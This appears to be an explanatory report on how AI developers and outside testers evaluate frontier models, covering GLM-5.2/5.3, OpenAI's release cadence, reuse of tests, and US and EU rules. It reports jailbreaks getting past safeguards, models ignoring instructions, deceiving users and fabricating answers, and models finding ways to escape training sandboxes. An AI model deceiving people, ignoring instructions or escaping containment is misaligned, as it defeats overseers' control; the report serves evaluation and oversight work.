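Developers that are a few months behind can learn from what others have already found. If a closed model is found to be capable of breaking into company networks, competing developers know to test for that ability next and can sometimes use the same tests. Testing for it then takes fewer resources than it took the first developer, so they have less excuse for not testing at all.

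### What outsiders found after release

Supporters of open weights also argue that outsiders can do much of the testing. Irregular, a security research company, ran GLM-5.2 itself for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, with tests ranging from single technical problems to open-ended searches for flaws in real software. SaferAI's experience shows that outsiders can sometimes measure an open-weight model's abilities more fully than those of a closed model that keeps refusing requests.

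Outsiders have since learned a lot about Z.ai's two most recent models. The times in the table start from the day Z.ai published each model's weights.

| Tester | Model | Main findings | Time after the weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | helped develop cyberattacks; blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models | 22 days to finish, 31 to publish |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | four to seven months behind closed models in hacking | about four to six weeks |
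| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | refused none of the hacking or biology tasks | probably about seven weeks |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | assessed its hacking abilities | 20 days |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | simple techniques got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time | 32 days |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once; repeatedly ignored instructions | up to 62 days |

Some of these results were reassuring. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks and hijacking attempts better than other Chinese open-weight models. Others warrant some caution. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and reported that the same attacks all failed against its own safeguarded models. Irregular's result came from simulations, though it was the strongest Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks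 in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

All of the testers published too late to prevent the release. A corrected version might replace the copies already downloaded, depending on the fault. Most people who use GLM-5.3 for ordinary work would probably want a version that follows instructions better, so that correction might spread widely. But people who use the model for cyberattacks would not switch to a version with stronger safeguards.

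Companies that offer downloaded models to their own customers can move every customer to a corrected version or add their own filters. The Next Web describes one filter, Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. These measures protect the public from misuse of those companies' services, but not from people who run the model privately.

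Late findings can also help defenders prepare. AISI suggests that defenders have only a few months before abilities now limited to closed models become available without the same safeguards. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI doubts that defenders can keep up, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a criminal group can. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems, but it has far more technical expertise than most hospitals.

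A developer also cannot count on outsiders to test its model at all. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were likely to be the best open-weight models at hacking. Outsiders might not test a less prominent model, even if it was unusually capable in biology.

The developer can at least use what outsiders find when it builds its next model. CAISI published its results for GLM-5.2 four weeks before Z.ai presented GLM-5.3, but Anthropic found that simple attacks still got past the new model's safeguards. The two organisations used different tests, so their results don't show whether the safeguards had improved.

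## Does a faster cadence leave less time for testing at AI companies?

In April 2025, people who tested OpenAI's models reported having days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI has released models more often since then, but it still reports a wide range of tests for its main ones. It repeats automated tests for new versions, reuses safeguards and human comparison scores from older ones, and runs long tests on one model while it releases others. OpenAI doesn't publish how long its own staff spend testing each version, so they may still have less time than before. OpenAI and Anthropic used the pauses they announced in late 2026 mostly for security and safeguards, with only one clear case of extra testing before a release.

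### What testers said in 2025

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's testers had only days to evaluate o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises the report, people involved described less thorough testing and too few resources. Sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

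OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models on specially prepared data to test whether someone could misuse them for purposes such as developing biological weapons. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI also tested checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

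OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required developers to fine-tune their models for such tests.

METR, which tested o3 before its release, wrote that it had done the testing in a relatively short time and had used only simple software to let the model act as an agent. It thought more effort might have brought out better performance from the model. METR's account is useful because it comes from a named organisation, whereas the newspaper relied largely on unnamed sources.

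The fall from six months to a few days probably overstates how much testing was lost. A company can quickly rerun tests it has already written, and GPT-4's testers had less earlier work to build on. But automation doesn't explain why OpenAI had no fine-tuning results for its newer models. OpenAI evidently could do such work, because a few months later it retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before publishing the weights. OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss after release, whereas it hosted the newer models for which it reportedly had not done this work.

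### Outside testers' time and access since then

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers may get early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's written reasoning. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, whatever they find, though some decline. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

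Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, the output of any version not yet public, including snapshots, is confidential. A tester who finds a fault in an early version may therefore need permission to describe it even after OpenAI has repaired it and released the finished model. SecureBio did report such a fault in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI doesn't always keep unfavourable results private. But because OpenAI has the power to approve publications, the absence of complaints from other testers is weak evidence that they had enough time.

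SecureBio gives the most precise account of testing time in 2026, saying it finished its report 18 days after getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had also told the Future of Life Institute that at least one outside tester of GPT-5.5 had more than two weeks of continuous access. Both periods are longer than the few days reported for o3. These figures don't show how much time OpenAI's own testers had, and SecureBio covered only biology.

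OpenAI has since begun to let some testers work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first participants. They evaluate OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring, and the alignment of its models. The rules provide for a secure workplace on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees, a way to settle disputes, and periods for disclosure before publication.

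Embedded testers could make frequent releases less of a problem, because they would not have to negotiate access or learn how OpenAI's systems work for each release. OpenAI announced the arrangement a day before it released GPT-6.2, so that release provides little evidence of how well the arrangement works.

### Fifteen months of OpenAI releases

The table covers OpenAI's text models from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2. It omits some releases, including GPT-5.4, GPT-6.1 Sol and products for images or speech. Many of the recent dates come from OpenAI's *Safety* news page, and the dates for the first three models come from its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* page.

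| Release | Date | Days since the row above | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | full card |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 | addendum |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 | update |
| GPT-5.5 | by 24 April 2026 | about 134 | full card |
| GPT-5.6, limited preview | 26 June 2026 | about 63 | card |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 13 | full card |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | full card |
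| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | 19 | appendix to the Astra card |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, new versions | 7 October 2026 | 15 | update |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | 19 | addendum to the Astra card |
| GPT-6 Luna, new version | 29 October 2026 | 3 | addendum |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November 2026 | 7 | full card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 12 | full card |

From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2, OpenAI documented a new or updated text model every 12 or 13 days on average. Its main models came out much less often. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public about 76 days after GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra 56 days after that, and GPT-6.2 Astra another 75 days later. The very short intervals come from smaller models and updates, which may need less testing if they are no more capable than a model OpenAI has already assessed.

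A six-month evaluation like GPT-4's would not fit between main models at this pace. One that began the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 would still have been running in December, after GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 had come out. Even SecureBio's 18 days are longer than the average gap between releases in the autumn.

OpenAI can still run tests of that length by overlapping them with other releases, much as Mozilla tested several Firefox versions at once. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on the day OpenAI published its addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra, and was still testing Astra when OpenAI updated Luna and launched GPT-6 Cyber. The gap between releases is therefore a poor measure of how long OpenAI tests each model.

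OpenAI limited access to the GPT-5.6 preview at first, at the US government's request, and planned to continue testing and working with partners before a wider release. The preview gave it thirteen days to do so before the general launch.

### Which tests OpenAI repeated and which results it reused

OpenAI's documents show reuse most clearly in updates and in versions that use more computing power. The Pro setting in this table lets a model work on several lines of reasoning at once.

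| Release | New or repeated tests | Carried over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | forbidden content, jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception, dangerous capabilities | safety results for GPT-5 Thinking, applied to the Pro setting |
| GPT-5.1 | forbidden content, jailbreaks, mental health, emotional reliance | most of GPT-5's safeguards |
| GPT-5.2 | the main behaviour tests and 11 of OpenAI's own tests of dangerous capabilities | most safeguards, and human scores for comparison |
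| GPT-5.5 | separate tests of Pro where OpenAI thought the extra computing could matter | most other safety results, applied to Pro |
| GPT-5.6, August update | dangerous capabilities, and new tests for users under 18 | GPT-5.6's safeguards |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | revised alignment tests | the general account in the Astra card |

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says OpenAI considered the Thinking model's results a good enough proxy for Pro's. This is reasonable for many tests of behaviour, since both use the same model. It is less reliable for tests of ability, because several attempts at a problem can succeed where one fails. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested Pro separately in certain cases.

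OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, gives the fullest account of testing for a release that closely followed another. GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, yet OpenAI reported four tests in biology, three in cybersecurity and four in AI self-improvement, as well as an outside evaluation of hacking ability. It based its conclusions in cybersecurity and self-improvement on final checkpoints, so the former employee's objection to testing unfinished models does not apply to those conclusions.

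Computers can score most of these tests, so OpenAI can repeat them whenever it has a new model. The human results in the card took more work. For a test of finding errors in laboratory instructions, OpenAI had recruited 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience. It could compare each new model with their scores without retesting them. The expert score for SecureBio's virology questions also seems to have stayed the same from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

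Reusing a human baseline is sensible as long as the test and the people's abilities haven't changed, but it can't replace an uplift trial. OpenAI did something closer to an uplift trial for GPT-5, when it asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios with a version that did not refuse. The experts judged how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI's update for GPT-5.2 has no section on such a panel.

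GPT-5.2 therefore fits the prediction from browser testing fairly well. OpenAI kept the automated benchmarks, reused human comparison scores and did not report a new expert panel. But a single release can't show that the short interval was the reason. OpenAI had already decided to treat GPT-5.2 as High in biology, so another panel might not have changed that decision.

### Precaution in place of a test

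OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same with GPT-5.2, which it described as "on the cusp" of that ability. Because it assumed the higher level of danger and applied the corresponding safeguards, OpenAI did not have to settle before release whether the models had this ability, which is difficult to determine.

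A developer that hosts its models can save a lot of testing time by assuming that a model is dangerous and adding safeguards, though the model will then refuse some harmless requests. The developer still has to test the safeguards, which now matter more. This precaution is much less useful to a developer that publishes weights. If it assumes that its model is dangerous, it has reason to keep the weights private, so it has more need of a test that could show whether the model is dangerous.

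A company that hosts its own model can also release it with known weaknesses and fix them later, as OpenAI chose to do with GPT-5.2 Instant. That model gave unsafe answers to about 12% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 2% for GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI found that errors by the automated grader explained some of the rise, but that the model also seemed to have become less safe in some cases. It released the model and planned to investigate the problem for future updates.

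This doesn't prove that OpenAI lacked time. GPT-5.2 Instant still did slightly better than an October version of GPT-5 Instant, and OpenAI may have thought the fault too minor to justify a delay. With another version likely within months, postponing the repair also mattered less than it would have on a yearly schedule.

OpenAI can also test on real users before a full launch. To estimate how often GPT-5.2 Thinking deceived people, it ran automated monitors over a large sample of conversations from a limited trial. The estimated rate was 1.6%, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Such trials produce a lot of evidence quickly, but it is mostly about ordinary use and may include few attempts to make a weapon.

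### Less testing, more automation or more reuse?

Faster releases don't seem to have simply led OpenAI to test less, because later cards for its main models don't cover fewer dangers or fewer outside tests. The GPT-5.2 update reports one outside evaluation of hacking, whereas the GPT-6.2 card includes work by AISI, SecureBio and Sequitur Research. But the number of outside testers has not risen steadily, since GPT-5 also had wide outside testing, covering long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking.

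OpenAI also ran biology tests for its Critical level on GPT-6.2. GPT-5.2 had needed only the tests for High, because OpenAI thought the model barely reached that level. The extra tests may reflect the models' growing abilities more than a general decision to test more.

OpenAI reuses some work from earlier releases and states what it carries over. For example, it gave the August update of GPT-5.6 the same safeguards as the original, but measured the model's dangerous abilities again at the highest reasoning effort. It measured ordinary safety at the lowest effort, since that is how most people use the model. This division of work is efficient as long as the model doesn't behave worse when it reasons for longer.

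Quick automated tests also make frequent releases manageable, because they help developers decide where slower testing is needed. In its system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI says it uses some tests of deception and forbidden content mainly to check whether a new model has become worse. It would investigate further only if it saw a larger decline in the most important categories.

Repeating a test on newer models can still find new faults. OpenAI had tested whether GPT-5 would admit that it could not see images missing from a prompt. On a version of this test that also required a strict answer format, GPT-5.2 Thinking made up an answer 89% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. But a fixed set of tests can't detect a danger that nobody has thought of, so the time of human experts and outside testers is harder to replace.

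The range of reported tests also doesn't show whether OpenAI had enough time to run each one well or to understand the results. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publishing the card, because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. Mistakes like this can happen at any pace, and nobody outside the company can tell whether a slower release would have prevented this one.

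OpenAI's cards have become longer as its releases have become more frequent. The last section of the GPT-5.2 update begins on page 25, while the assessment of dangerous capabilities in the GPT-6 Astra card doesn't begin until page 71. Length alone can't establish how much testing OpenAI did, because pages and effort can change at very different rates. If a full assessment takes 200 staff-days and fills 100 pages, and an update takes 5 staff-days and fills 25 pages, then publishing four updates after a full card doubles the total number of pages but adds only 10% to the staff-days spent on testing.

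A short document can understate how much testing was done. If staff repeat every test and find no important change, they may need only a few pages and a reference to the previous card. To tell a thorough short update from a careless one, readers would need the dates of each test, the version tested and the staff time spent, but OpenAI seldom gives all three.

### A brief comparison with Anthropic and Google

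Anthropic has also used both supplements and full cards. In August 2025 it published an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 after deciding that the model was not different enough from Opus 4 to require a full new assessment, though it still ran some tests. In 2026 it published one system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and another for their successors, although the version numbers suggest a small change.

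Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro relied partly on its report for Gemini 3 Pro, so anyone who wants to know how Google tested the newer model has to read both documents and work out which findings apply. Google may not have reused all the old results, because a card can refer to an earlier report for its methods and still give new scores.

All three companies reuse earlier work, so OpenAI's faster schedule can't be the only reason it does so. Testing a closely related model from scratch would often be wasteful on any schedule. But many small changes can add up to a large one while each document refers back to the one before. A full assessment after a certain amount of change, or at fixed intervals, would limit this risk.

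### When an update requires a new assessment

California, New York and the European Union have each tried to define when a developer can no longer rely on an old assessment. None requires a new assessment for every small change, and California largely lets the developer decide when one is needed.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

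The law requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides when a model has been substantially modified, and to follow that framework. It sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification and no minimum number of tests or testing days. A company could therefore comply with a fast automated assessment if its framework called for nothing more.

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. It applies alongside the company's Preparedness Framework, which can go beyond what the law requires. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the new framework covers harms such as a single incident that could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A modification could therefore annoy many users without raising any risk the framework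 covers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, and it has the same trigger, a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers that work out a sensible definition of "substantially modified" for one state can probably use it in the other.

The European Union's Code of Practice requires a company that has signed it to update its report on a model if the company has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must complete the new assessment before offering the changed model. It must also normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

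GLM-5.3 shows how these approaches differ, because it was much better at hacking than its predecessor. Under the Code, a developer could hardly argue that the predecessor's cyber assessment still held. Under California's law, the answer would depend first on how the developer had defined a substantial modification, though a definition that missed such a change would be hard to defend.

Developers that publish a model's weights still have these duties. California's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so it covers downloads as well as hosted access. The EU exempts some open-source models from certain documentation rules, but not models it classifies as posing systemic risk.

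The rules are less clear when a company publishes the unchanged weights of a model it already hosts. California's trigger refers to a new or modified model, and this model would be neither. The Code's test is whether the earlier case for safety still holds, which it probably wouldn't if that case relied on filters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explicitly gives the release of weights as an example of a change that can make earlier assessments of a model inapplicable.

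Once the weights are public, other people can modify the model more often than its developer does. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally counts as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, and could make the model much more dangerous without requiring anyone to assess it again. This is one reason for the original developer to test for such changes before release.

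### Whether the pauses of late 2026 added testing

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was slowing some of its work, including a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity.

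By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and completed additional evaluations of Astra, according to its *Path to Astra*. It concluded from these that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided that the model needed stronger safeguards and released it two days later. This is the clearest case of extra testing during a slowdown, though OpenAI might have run the same tests without one.

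OpenAI's next pause, from 20 September to 1 October, had less to do with releases. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This initially left less time for testing those models. The pause didn't stop other launches, since OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the Astra card on 22 September.

OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the isolated environments in which it trains and tests new ones. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists the problems the models found, including ways to escape from virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. This serious testing of OpenAI's containment makes it less dangerous to evaluate a powerful model, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the finished product would be to the public.

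The changes in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, could matter more for later releases. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. It also prepares safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough. If reviewers find the evidence insufficient, they can ask for another test before the model moves to the next stage.

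How much testing this adds will depend on whether reviewers can delay a launch. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice. OpenAI published the new process a day after releasing GPT-6.2, so there has been little time to see whether it changes release dates.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so there is no finished model to test during the delay, but Anthropic can use the time to prepare its tests.

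Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Financial Times' sources also blamed this kind of competition for OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025. A company worried about falling behind will find it easier to add a week of automated testing than a six-month trial.

Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The hold has no fixed length, so Anthropic has to test the filters to know when to end it. Those tests would improve the evidence about its safeguards, but they need not include more work on what the underlying model can do.

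As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. The wait applies to internal work, where a misaligned model could affect its successors before any customer uses it. Anthropic could spend those days on alignment tests, but the promise to wait doesn't commit it to running any. SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days, four days longer than the wait.
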